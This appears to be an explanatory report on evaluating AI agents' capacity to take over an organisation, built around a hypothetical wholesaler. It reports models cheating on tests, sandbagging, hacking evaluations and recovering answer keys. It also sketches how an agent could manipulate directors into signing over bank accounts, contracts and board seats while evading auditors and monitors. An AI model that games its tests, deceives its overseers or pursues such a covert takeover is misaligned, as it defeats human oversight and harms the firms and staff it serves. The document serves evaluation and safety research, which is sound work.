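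In other respects a director is an easier target. The agent knows the director's habits and has done months of reliable work for them. It also doesn't have to change any deeply held view, since approving a new supplier is routine. If the agent prepares the figures, the director may have nothing independent to check them against, and inaccurate claims would be about as hard to spot as they were for Hackenburg and colleagues' participants. The effect of persuasion fades, but that offers limited protection, because a contract remains signed after the director has changed their mind.

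The experiments therefore can't provide a number for the wholesaler, but they make it hard to argue that models lack the skill to persuade. A developer who says its agent could not manipulate a finance director needs to base that claim on some feature of the job, such as independent figures or a second signature.

A board vote makes the difference between open and covert persuasion larger. Suppose a proposal needs three votes from five directors, and each has an independent 30% chance of supporting it. It would pass about 16% of the time. If the agent raised each director's chance by 21 points, the effect of an open conversation on basic income, the proposal would pass about 52% of the time. A 1-point rise, as in the covert version, would increase that chance only to about 18%. Real directors talk to one another, so one sceptic could change the minds of those the agent had persuaded, or a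 convinced chairman could do most of the persuading for the agent. Neither study examined people deciding as a group.

Evaluators could test this more directly by hiring experienced finance directors to spend a day at the replica wholesaler, with realistic accounts and a bonus for good decisions. Half would work with an ordinary agent and half with an agent instructed to get a particular bad contract signed. If 10% of the first group and 30% of the second signed it, the evaluators would need about 62 directors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Recruiting that many would be hard, but Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 56 elite debaters.

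### An AI that manages staff

Influence over an organisation also includes directing its staff. The agents in CEO-Bench and Vending-Bench bargain with customers and suppliers, which is a poor test of whether they can direct colleagues. Andon Market, Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco, is a closer test because a version of Claude manages real workers there.

Employment Practices Solutions' *What Happens When AI is in Charge?* (2026), which summarises reporting by *Time*, describes how Claude came to dismiss a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Claude was slow to react because the employee handbook had dropped out of its working memory, and it had told staff not to worry about lateness. After someone at Andon Labs asked it to find the handbook, Claude noticed the pattern and advised the human manager to issue a formal warning. The Andon Labs employee told Claude that there had been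 several earlier warnings and that they had asked the worker to consider whether the job was "really the right fit". Claude then recommended dismissal.

Andon Labs acknowledged that this was a leading question. A person prompted Claude to look for the problem, supplied some of the evidence and hinted at the answer. The case is therefore weak evidence that an AI could manage staff independently, and even weaker evidence that it could do so against the employer's wishes. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs said that a human manager would have acted much earlier. This is plausible, and it implies that the AI's forgetfulness limited its control, because staff soon start asking somebody else when a manager's rules change from month to month.

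But the AI did affect how people behaved. The workers came to see it as a lenient manager, and its tolerance of lateness may have encouraged them to be late more often. Andon Labs had put the AI in charge, so following its instructions was part of the job. An agent that took over as manager without permission would have to impersonate someone or persuade the staff that it had been given the job.

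Evaluators running similar trials should record who first suggested each decision, who supplied the evidence and who carried it out, because the headline "AI fired a worker" can describe anything from an AI acting alone to a manager using one to write the dismissal letter. It would also help to have the human owner overrule the AI in front of the staff and see whose instruction they follow.

### From access to lasting authority

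Suppose the wholesaler's agent has administrator accounts, and the finance director usually takes its advice. It still doesn't have authority over the company, because both advantages depend on nobody seriously objecting. Lasting authority means that banks, suppliers, staff and courts keep following the agent's instructions after the directors have told them to stop. Cyber ranges have no banks or courts, and persuasion experiments end before anyone can object, so neither tests whether an agent could gain lasting authority.

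The problem is clearest with bank accounts. To keep control of the wholesaler's money, the agent would need the bank to change the list of people who can give it instructions, and then to keep using the new list when the real directors complained.

**Contracts** can remain binding after the agent loses access. If the agent used a director's email account to agree a five-year supply deal, the wholesaler might have trouble getting out of it, because courts sometimes hold a company to an agreement that the other side reasonably believed the company had authorised. But the deal would give rights to the supplier, and would help the agent only if the agent also had some hold over the supplier.

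An agent's authority over staff depends on paying them as well as giving them instructions. The warehouse team might follow forged emails for a few days, but most would stop coming to work if the directors froze the bank account and wages went unpaid.

**Ownership** is probably the hardest to take. The wholesaler's shareholders can vote to replace the directors. An agent could alter the company's record of who holds the shares, but a court can correct it. An agent also can't own shares itself, so it would need a person or another company to hold them. That shareholder could sell the shares or switch the agent off, and the agent could not go to court to stop them.

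The agent's best chance may be to avoid a dispute. It could prepare figures that make each change look sensible and let the directors sign the papers themselves. They might first approve a new name on the bank account, then a long contract, then a new director who relies on the agent. Because every document would be genuine, the result would be much harder to reverse than a break-in. The plan would take months and require both access and influence, and it would have to withstand questions from an auditor or a suspicious shareholder.

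Nobody can use cyber range results to estimate the chance of a seizure without some idea of how likely the last step is, which is turning access into lasting authority. If the chance of that step were one in 1,000, improving from 30% to 100% on a cyber range would raise the overall chance from 3 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If it were one in two, the same improvement would raise the overall chance from 15% to 50%.

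Evaluators could test the last step by assuming that the agent has already broken in. They would give it administrator accounts at the replica wholesaler, a month of ordinary work with people playing the directors, and instructions to secure lasting control. Experienced bank staff, solicitors and suppliers would follow their normal procedures. The evaluators would tell the directors what the agent had been doing, on a date unknown to the agent, and record how long the directors took to regain control of the accounts, contracts, staff and votes. A skilled human insider should attempt the same task with the same access. If the human did just as well, the evaluators would have found a weakness in the company that would exist without AI.

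Each run would occupy many professionals for weeks, so evaluators could do only a few. If the agent failed all three of three runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. Testing individual steps would take less time. In an afternoon, a dozen bank employees could each handle a request to change the people named on an account, followed by a call from a director who objects. If they all side with the director, the agent is unlikely to keep the wholesaler's money that way, and the evaluators can use the longer runs to test whether it could get the directors to sign the change themselves.

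## Testing whether a model can plan for weeks and go unnoticed

An agent would need months to get the wholesaler's directors to sign away their own powers, while also doing the finance office's ordinary work. It would have to remember what it had told each director, choose when to propose each change, and drop a plan if an auditor's questions made it too risky, all tasks where skill at breaking into computers helps very little.

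The agent would also have to stay hidden, because the directors could stop the plan at any point before it was finished. If somebody at the firm had an independent 1% chance of noticing the scheme each day, the scheme would have about a 40% chance of going unnoticed for 90 days. With a 5% daily chance of discovery, that would fall to about 1%. An agent caught plotting at work is unlikely to be able to try again, whereas one attacking a simulated network can often retry a failed step.

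### How evaluators estimate a time horizon

Researchers usually measure whether a model can manage long tasks by its time horizon, a metric that Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes the calculation in three steps. Researchers time human experts on many tasks, estimate how the model's chance of success changes with task length, and find the length at which that chance equals a chosen level, often 50%.

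Suppose evaluators give an agent 20 tasks of each of four lengths:

| Time a human needs | Tasks completed | Success rate | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 18 of 20 | 90% | 9 to 1 |
| 1 hour | 15 of 20 | 75% | 3 to 1 |
| 4 hours | 10 of 20 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 16 hours | 5 of 20 | 25% | 1 to 3 |

Each time the tasks become four times as long, this agent's odds of success fall by two-thirds. Its 50% time horizon is 4 hours. Its 80% horizon, where the odds of success are 4 to 1, is about 42 minutes. Real results are less regular, so researchers fit a curve to them. If one mistake could expose the whole plan, the 80% horizon is more relevant than the 50% one, and a horizon at an even higher success rate would be better.

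The horizon is measured in human working time, so an agent with a 40-hour horizon might need only an afternoon for a task that takes a person 40 hours. It might also be unable to control a company for 40 hours, because METR's time-horizon tasks are mostly self-contained software jobs. An agent controlling the wholesaler might have to answer a query from the bank on day 3 and deal with a new auditor on day 19.

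The standard method also assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested this using 228 tasks and 26 AIs, and found that difficulty hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed 30 minutes some time ago, so this easier range can't explain their recent gains.

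METR's analysis treats the human times as exact, which is another source of error. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error as large as the normal spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The trend is therefore more trustworthy than any single horizon, and a developer shouldn't base a safety argument on a model scoring slightly below some number of hours.

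### METR's November 2026 update

In January 2026 the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest 50% horizon on software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March this already looked much too conservative, as she acknowledged in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, up from about five for Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released only two and a half months before it.

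Kinniment and colleagues updated METR's estimates in November, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that leading models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. According to Cotra, it doubled a little less than twice a year between 2019 and 2025, so it grew less than fourfold a year.

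If the faster rate continued, leading models would go from a working week to a working month, about 160 hours, in around seven months.

Measuring these horizons is getting harder, partly because the tasks are too short for newer models. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most tasks used in the original calculation took people eight hours or less. As a result, the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explains that METR had far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and that it more often estimated how long people took on the long ones instead of measuring it.

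Measuring those times is expensive. If three contractors at £60 an hour each complete a 160-hour task, the evaluator pays £28,800, and 20 such tasks would cost £576,000. Each task would also take a contractor about a month, during which horizons would grow by about a fifth at the current rate.

A long horizon may also overstate what a model can do in a real job. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's results with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If the OpenAI ratio held, a model with an extrapolated horizon of ten hours would have a horizon of only about 18 minutes on real work at OpenAI, at the same success rate.

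Naam's ratios are rough because the extrapolation converts scores on a general index of AI ability into METR horizons. But OpenAI has reported a gap too. Its models do worse on work assigned by its employees than on METR's original tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review. An evaluator of the wholesaler's agent should therefore treat a working week as an estimate for well-defined software work and expect a shorter horizon for office politics.

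### Judgement, where success is hard to check

METR had already found a similar divide in early 2026. For its Frontier Risk Report, it studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It drew on six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges, and information about how the companies used their agents. The challenges ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight.

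The agents were strong at tasks where progress was easy to check, such as rebuilding existing software, finding security flaws and making programs faster. They could complete projects of this kind that would take human experts days or weeks. In one benchmark, MirrorCode, they recreated complex programs in a different programming language without seeing the original code. But they were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth, and working out what an opponent knows and is likely to do.

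When work is easy to check, an agent can run a test, see that its program fails and try again. Easy checks also help developers train the model. Newsroom America explains that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has improved models' coding and mathematics because computers can check the answers automatically. An agent trying to take over the wholesaler would get much less feedback. It might not learn that the finance director was suspicious until the bank froze the account.

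Newer models seem to have better judgement than older ones, but it is not yet good. In the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its researchers score them. Newsroom America reports that METR's employees did not consider any of the designs useful. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both findings can be true if METR's bar for an acceptable design is lower than its standard for one it would use. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

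*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested models' judgement. Epoch gave the models its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and marked the results against the standards it applies to employees. In October the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it. The average excludes a basic chart-making task, which Epoch had dropped after Fable 5.1 learned to do it acceptably most of the time.

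In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six models, none of which met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, the same as its predecessor in October, while Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. If the tasks and marking stayed the same, Fable improved by 17 points within weeks. The two new models score about the same on Epoch's general benchmark index, so the index would have been a poor predictor of which did better at real work.

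Some of the failures wouldn't matter much in a takeover. Epoch marked Fable 5.1 down for a cluttered chart, but that flaw would not stop an agent from misleading the wholesaler's directors. GPT-6 Astra made a more relevant mistake. In a pilot experiment on other models, it set their word budget so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. An agent at the wholesaler might make a similar error if its emails to a director went to a spam folder and it took the silence for consent.

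Hong also found that models relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work. An agent with those habits might follow a bad plan for weeks without seeing that it was bad.

### What developers measure about concealment

Covert capability is a model's ability to go unnoticed while undermining the oversight used to evaluate and restrain it. In its April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic considered three abilities that contribute to covert capability: opaque reasoning, secret keeping, and careful and decisive action.

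**Opaque reasoning** is reasoning that leaves no readable trace. Models usually write out their reasoning on hard problems, and a monitor can read it. Evaluators compare a model's performance with and without written reasoning to find out how much it can do without writing. METR tested models without written reasoning on four benchmarks and obtained information about how the models were built. It concluded that none of the four companies' most capable models could carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down.

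A METR researcher working inside Anthropic spent weeks testing its monitoring software by playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But METR judged that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. A model would have to write such notes, so METR thought models at that time would find it very hard to disable or fool the monitors. That conclusion applies to the designs METR examined in early 2026, so evaluators need to reassess it whenever a developer changes how its models reason.

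**Secret keeping** is easier to test. Evaluators give the model a password that it must never reveal, even in its reasoning, and an investigator then questions the model for more than 100 turns. *Covert Capabilities*, a summary of tests in Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, reports that no model reliably kept the secret over a long conversation. Claude Opus 4.6 had still kept it about 20% of the time after 120 turns. Mythos Preview's rate approached zero by turns 60 to 80, although it was the more capable model overall.

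Opus 4.6's result is consistent with a 1.3% chance of giving the password away at each turn. At that rate, it would keep the secret through ten questions about 87% of the time. The test is therefore reassuring about an agent that someone interrogates at length, but less so about an agent that gets a couple of questions a day from a finance director with no reason to suspect anything.

**Careful and decisive action** means waiting for a real opportunity, then acting correctly the first time. Some tests examine this by asking a model to complete a hidden task without a monitor noticing. *Covert Capabilities* summarises tests in which the baseline rate of unnoticed success was 5.4% on one set of exercises, SHADE-Arena, and 1.2% on another, Minimal-LinuxBench. Telling models to be selective about when to act did not improve stealth overall. If a plan needed three unnoticed successes in a row,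 each with an independent 5.4% chance, it would work about once in 6,400 attempts. Many of the failed attempts would give staff a chance to discover the plan.

### Anthropic's conclusions about its own models

Anthropic concluded with "moderate confidence" that Mythos Preview could not reliably perform complex covert tasks. It also expected monitors reviewing the model's activity afterwards to detect the actions needed for most of its risk pathways. Anthropic rated the overall risk as very low, but higher than for previous models.

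Anthropic bases part of its argument on experience with earlier models. It believes they could not have hidden a consistent harmful goal across a very large number of uses, so warning signs would have appeared if any of them had had one. Anthropic gave this argument less weight for Mythos Preview because the jump in capability from Opus 4.6 was larger than the jumps between previous releases.

The argument would also fail for a model that never risked discovery and either did nothing or acted only in ways that stayed unnoticed for months. Anthropic thought this very unlikely for Opus 4.6 or any weaker model, because it would have expected to notice less successful attempts at this strategy first. That is reasonable for models that can't reliably keep a password secret through 120 turns of questioning, but the reasoning gets weaker as models get better at acting covertly. The tests share this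 weakness to some extent, since a model that is good at hiding might also hide that ability from its testers.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's August risk report covers the period to 15 July and discloses an unreleased internal model, called Model 2. The risk report also raised Anthropic's risk rating to "low". That rating depends on how likely the models are to attempt something harmful as well as on how stealthy they are, so the rise does not by itself mean that they had become stealthier. Greater autonomy at work could also raise it.

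None of the covert-capability tests described here covers a month of office work. Evaluators could come closer to that by running the agent at the replica wholesaler for ten separate months and giving it a hidden objective in a random half of them. An experienced auditor would then read the records and judge in which months the agent had the hidden objective. Someone guessing would get at least nine of the ten right only about 1% of the time, so a score that high would be good evidence that the auditor could detect the agent's scheme.

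### Whether newer models are better at hiding

Public evidence that models are improving is much weaker for stealth than for long software tasks. Mythos Preview was better than its predecessor at hidden side tasks, but worse than Opus 4.6 at keeping a password. In Irregular's later tests, GPT-6 Astra was barely better than GPT-5.6 Sol at avoiding detection, though it was far better at completing a long attack on a simulated network.

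Models also show some signs of anticipating what an opponent will do. In Andon Labs' vending-machine simulation, Claude Fable 5 worked out how to make a competitor dependent on its supplies. But that competitor was another AI agent, busy running its own business and not looking for a plot. A company's auditor or security team has more reason to be suspicious, can compare records from several sources, and can ask the agent's human colleagues what they have seen.

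METR's description from early 2026 therefore still seems broadly right, but the agents' strengths have grown considerably and their judgement is catching up. It would be risky to assume that they are no stealthier than they were in April. Developers should repeat the covert-capability tests on each major new model and publish the results, particularly if they will use the model internally.

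## Checking whether the test results can be trusted

Tests can understate or overstate what an agent can do, so readers of a test report need to check for both errors. Suppose evaluators tell a wholesaler's directors that an agent tried to take control of a replica of their firm and failed every time. The agent may lack the ability, but it may also have had poor tools or failed on purpose. A reported success can also be wrong, because the agent may have found the answer key instead of doing the task.

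### Getting too little out of a model

Elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance in a test. Poor elicitation can produce a score far below what the model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a cybersecurity test in which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the software flaws of one common type. When another team gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

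Evaluators can keep improving the agent's instructions and tools until further changes stop helping, as in METR's 2024 protocol. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) also describes sampling many answers and keeping the best, and fine-tuning, which means training the model further on the skill being tested.

Too little time or computing power is easier to spot, because runs end while the agent is still making progress. Evaluators should report how many runs ended this way and repeat some of them with higher limits.

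Refusals also lower a score without revealing much about ability. If an agent refuses 12 of 20 tasks and completes 6 of the other 8, it succeeds at 30% of all the tasks but 75% of those it tried. UK AISI avoids this problem in its cyber tests by switching safeguards off. Evaluators who can't do this should at least count refusals separately from failures.

### Sandbagging and evaluation awareness

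Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability in a test. It is possible in principle, since Grey and Segerie describe research in which people made models do badly on tests of dangerous abilities while maintaining their scores on general tests.

A sandbagging model can look much like an incapable one, so evaluators check for inconsistencies. The wholesaler's agent might move records between two databases when the accountant asks, then fail at the same job when the test describes it as theft. A new model's failure on a test that all its predecessors had passed would also be suspicious.

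Fine-tuning may expose some sandbagging, because a model that was only pretending to lack a skill may start using it after a little training. But Barnett and Thiergart point out that fine-tuning requires examples to train on. People can write examples of known security flaws, but not of a kind of flaw that only the model has discovered.

Outside evaluators also depend on what developers tell them. METR used GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's reasoning traces when assessing the model, along with OpenAI's assertions about elicitation and the pressures the model had faced in training. Anthropic reported very little sandbagging by its later model Mythos 5.1, which is mildly reassuring, but a developer can report only the sandbagging it notices.

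Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In a capability test, an aware model could sandbag, meaning deliberately underperform. In a propensity test, it may behave better because it believes someone is watching, which could make it look safer than it is.

Newer models often recognise tests. METR observed substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the test environment when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which web-research benchmark it was taking. Anthropic documented 18 attempts by the model to recover the answer key, two of which succeeded.

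Making a test more realistic can help, but this gets harder as models get better at noticing artificial details. Evaluators with access to a model's internals can instead suppress its recognition of the test and run the test again, as Anthropic did in its 24-hour review of Mythos Preview. If the model behaves much worse the second time, its good behaviour in the first test is weak evidence of how it will behave in real use.

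### Cheating

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking an action that is outside a task's scope or against its rules to reach the goal by a shortcut. The label doesn't imply that the model meant to deceive anyone. The institute used an AI monitor to look for cheating in its cyber tests, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

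| Model | Runs in which it tried to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

These are minimum figures, because the monitor may have missed some attempts. They also count attempts rather than successes. The institute's staff review transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and as far as they know, cheating has not inflated any published score.

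Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check, because the models did not consistently admit to it and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Reading their reasoning can also miss cheating. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning trace in 87% of its cheating cases, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the unauthorised action in 40% of its cases.

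METR produced evidence more directly relevant to capability scores. In early 2026, it found that agents had hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated in a substantial share of apparently successful runs on long tasks. The advocacy newsletter *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* puts the share at 16%. At that rate, an agent that seems to complete 50 of 100 long tasks has completed only 42 without cheating.

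Counting cheating runs as failures can make a model's score too low, because an agent that cheated might have been able to do the task properly. Discarding those runs doesn't solve this. When METR did so with GPT-5.6 Sol, it had no data left for several of its most informative long tasks. The best remedy is to fix the flaw that allowed the cheating and run the test again.

Cheating rates also depend heavily on the task, so the rate on one test is a poor guide to how much cheating has distorted the results of another. Rogero notes that Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of MirrorCode, the test in which agents recreate existing programs.

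METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes two ways of detecting cheating. On some tasks, researchers inspected unusually high scores. When they found cheating, they read every run of that task and found many more attempts, since most failed cheats don't produce a high score. On pass-or-fail tasks, METR had a second model look for suspicious behaviour. Both methods raised many false alarms, so people still had to check the results. In a later experiment on agents with hidden side tasks, METR found that detection depended on how strong the monitoring model was relative to the agent. Evaluators may therefore need to upgrade their monitors with each new generation of models.

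Telling a model not to cheat does little to prevent cheating. In METR results from 2025 that Rogero reproduces, the cheating rate was 80% with the original instructions, 80% when researchers added "Please do not cheat", and 95% when they asked for only the methods the task's designer had probably intended.

Removing the openings for cheating helps more, but evaluators have to keep doing it. When Anthropic audited the simulated computer tasks it had used in training Mythos 5.1, it found that around half of them rewarded cheating or left an opening for it. The tasks had seemed sound because older models had not found these openings.

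Evaluators should also make sure that each task is possible. The UK institute once set an impossible task by accident, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. A few deliberately impossible tasks can still be useful, because any model that appears to pass them must have cheated.

### Leaked answers and easy settings

The answers to a test may be in a model's training data, or the model may be able to find them online. In June 2026 the coding company Cursor had an auditor model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a well-known set of programming problems. According to Rogero, the auditor classified 63% of the successful attempts as retrieving a known solution instead of working one out. At that rate, a model that scored 60% would have worked out its own solutions to only about 22% of the problems.

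When a test has leaked, a model usually scores higher on its published tasks than on new tasks of the same difficulty. Evaluators can avoid leaks by writing private tasks and restricting internet access, but agents sometimes look for a way around the restriction. Grey and Segerie describe the precautions taken in FrontierMath, a mathematics test whose problems were unpublished and had less than a 1% chance of being solved by guessing.

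Evaluators should change the names, passwords and account balances at the replica wholesaler between runs, so that an agent can't succeed by remembering an earlier version. They could also ask it to report a random number from the payroll file, which it can learn only by opening the file.

Unrealistically easy settings are harder to remove because realistic ones are expensive to build. The UK's Zero Energy range had no security team defending it, and some simulated suppliers in Vending-Bench believed false prices that a real supplier might have questioned. Evaluators can estimate how much such features matter by adding the missing obstacle in some runs. If an agent takes over the replica in 8 of 10 runs when nobody is watching but in 1 of 10 when an experienced IT manager is, the first figure is a poor guide to what would happen at a firm with an attentive IT manager. A test can also be unrealistically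 hard, for instance if it denies the agent the internet access it would have at work.

### Tests that every new model passes

A test saturates when new models pass nearly all of it. It can then still confirm that a model has an ability, but it no longer sets an upper limit on that ability. If an agent passes every task in a set whose longest task takes a person eight hours, its time horizon might be 20 hours or 2,000, and its score would be about the same. METR ran into this problem when its hardest software tasks could not set a clear upper limit on Mythos 5's abilities.

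When METR (2026) expanded its software tasks in January, it acknowledged that relatively few of them were still beyond the newest models. The same problem has since affected a test of how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning, which matters for concealment. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra came close to passing the whole set of tasks, so the researchers could only place its 50% time horizon without written reasoning between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, they had predicted a horizon of about 7 minutes by 2028.

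This result matters because METR's confidence in monitoring depended partly on models being unable to do long chains of reasoning without writing them down. Half an hour of human work is still far too little to plan a takeover of a company. But METR reached its conclusion before Astra, and a saturated test is poor evidence that it still holds.

Developers should therefore keep some tests that their best model clearly fails, and replace them before it stops failing.

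### How much 60 failures can rule out

An agent that fails every test run could still succeed in a later one. Suppose an agent tries to take over the replica wholesaler 60 times and never succeeds. If its true chance of success in each run is *p*, its chance of failing all 60 runs is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 4.9%, so evaluators can say with 95% confidence only that the agent's success rate is no higher than about 4.9%.

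An agent that succeeds in 4.9% of attempts would succeed at least once in 100 independent attempts about 99% of the time (1 − 0.951¹⁰⁰). The true rate could be much lower than 4.9%, or zero, but 60 failures can't rule out an agent that would almost certainly succeed given 100 attempts.

| Runs, all failures | Highest success rate per run (95% confidence) | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
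|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 99% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 5,840 | 0.05% | 5% |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy was $168 a run, and at that rate 5,840 runs would cost about $980,000. A large developer could afford this for an automated test, but nobody could do that many runs with real bank staff and solicitors taking part.

The calculation assumes that every run is independent and has the same chance of success. If the 60 runs are really six attempts at each of ten tasks, and the agent tends to fail a given task for the same reason every time, the evidence is closer to that from ten runs than from 60. Ten failures in ten runs would be consistent with a success rate of up to 26%.

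Independence matters for the 100 later attempts too. Suppose 4.9% of wholesalers have a weakness that the agent can always exploit, and the others have none. An agent that attacks 100 different wholesalers will almost certainly get into at least one, but an agent that attacks the same wholesaler 100 times has only a 4.9% chance of getting in.

The 99% figure also holds only if failures have no consequences. If each failed attempt carried a 20% chance that staff would notice and remove the agent for good, its chance of ever succeeding would fall to about 20%.

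Finally, the test has to resemble the real situation, the marking has to catch every success, and the agent has to be trying. More runs don't make up for sandbagging, because an agent that fails on purpose can do so in every run. Evaluators should also report how far each run got. Sixty runs that stopped at the first locked file are more reassuring than 60 that reached the bank account and then made one mistake, although both give the same result in the table.

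### How good the published evidence is

In a review published in October 2026, Uuk and colleagues systematically tried to judge the quality of the evidence on loss of control in 19 studies. They made 25 assessments in all, because some studies covered more than one of the eight properties.

Three of the researchers independently rated each assessment on three kinds of validity, and the majority view decided the rating:

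- Construct validity is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A model might recognise a test because it memorised the questions, not because it understands its situation.
- Content validity is whether the test covers the whole property. A test of resistance to shutdown covers only part of self-preservation.
- External validity is whether the result would hold outside the experiment.

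Each rating was "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient". If a study received even one "insufficient", its evidence was classed as "speculative". If most of its ratings were "proceed with caution", the property was classed as "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on whether the finding supported it. If most were "reasonable", the property was classed as "highly plausible" or "highly implausible". Uuk and colleagues then combined the studies for each property and checked how stricter or more generous scoring would change the result.

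| Property | Assessments | Verdict | Strict scoring | Generous scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
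| Self-preservation | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

Overall, they judged loss of control to be "weakly plausible". Like their rating for replication, this describes the evidence and is not a probability. It also wasn't calculated from the eight properties, since nobody has a validated model of how they would combine.

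None of the 19 studies received a "reasonable" rating for external validity. Many of the deception experiments, for example, gave the model a goal and strongly nudged it towards deceiving someone. These experiments are useful evidence that a model can deceive, but weaker evidence that it would do so during routine work such as processing invoices.

Uuk and colleagues chose influential studies rather than searching for every relevant one, which probably favoured work with striking positive results. They note that this bias makes their cautious verdict of "weakly plausible" more notable, because even evidence tilted towards alarming findings did not justify a stronger one. But their rules can also discard useful information, because a study with a clear positive finding and one serious flaw gets the same label as a study that found almost nothing.

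The main reason not to rely on the verdict now is that the studies tested models available up to mid-2025. The verdict on situational awareness already looks out of date, because Opus 4.6 has since identified a benchmark and searched for its answers. The evidence on persuasion is also stronger now that Hackenburg and colleagues have published their experiments. The review is most useful as a guide to which kinds of evidence are weak, and evidence of external validity is still the weakest.

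### Whether evaluations can show that a model is safe

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that evaluations of this kind, however thorough, can never establish that a model is safe. A test can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, because better elicitation might turn a failure into a success.

They think this problem is worse for a model acting on its own than for human misuse. To assess misuse, evaluators need only be better than criminals at getting dangerous work out of the model, which is difficult but possible in principle. But a misaligned model might be better at using its own abilities than any evaluator is at eliciting them. Tests that tempt a model to misbehave can reveal bad behaviour but can't prove that the model would always behave well. Evaluators also can't test for dangers nobody has thought of.

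Barnett and Thiergart also doubt that tests will give enough warning. Developers often look for precursors, which are less dangerous abilities that they expect to appear before more dangerous ones. This works only if the precursors do appear first, and early enough for somebody to run the test and act on the result.

GPT-5.6 Sol never finished the Zero Energy range and GPT-6 Astra always did, so that range alone gave no warning. But Mythos Preview had already finished one of the UK institute's easier ranges in April, so anybody following the whole series could see that harder networks might be next. Evaluators are more likely to get a useful warning from a series of increasingly difficult tests than from a single test at the difficulty where models become dangerous.

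Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluations are useful when they demonstrate an ability, because safeguards must then cope with at least that ability, and developers and governments have a shared fact to act on. They add that waiting for such a result is risky, because people must act, at the latest, once a model shows the ability.

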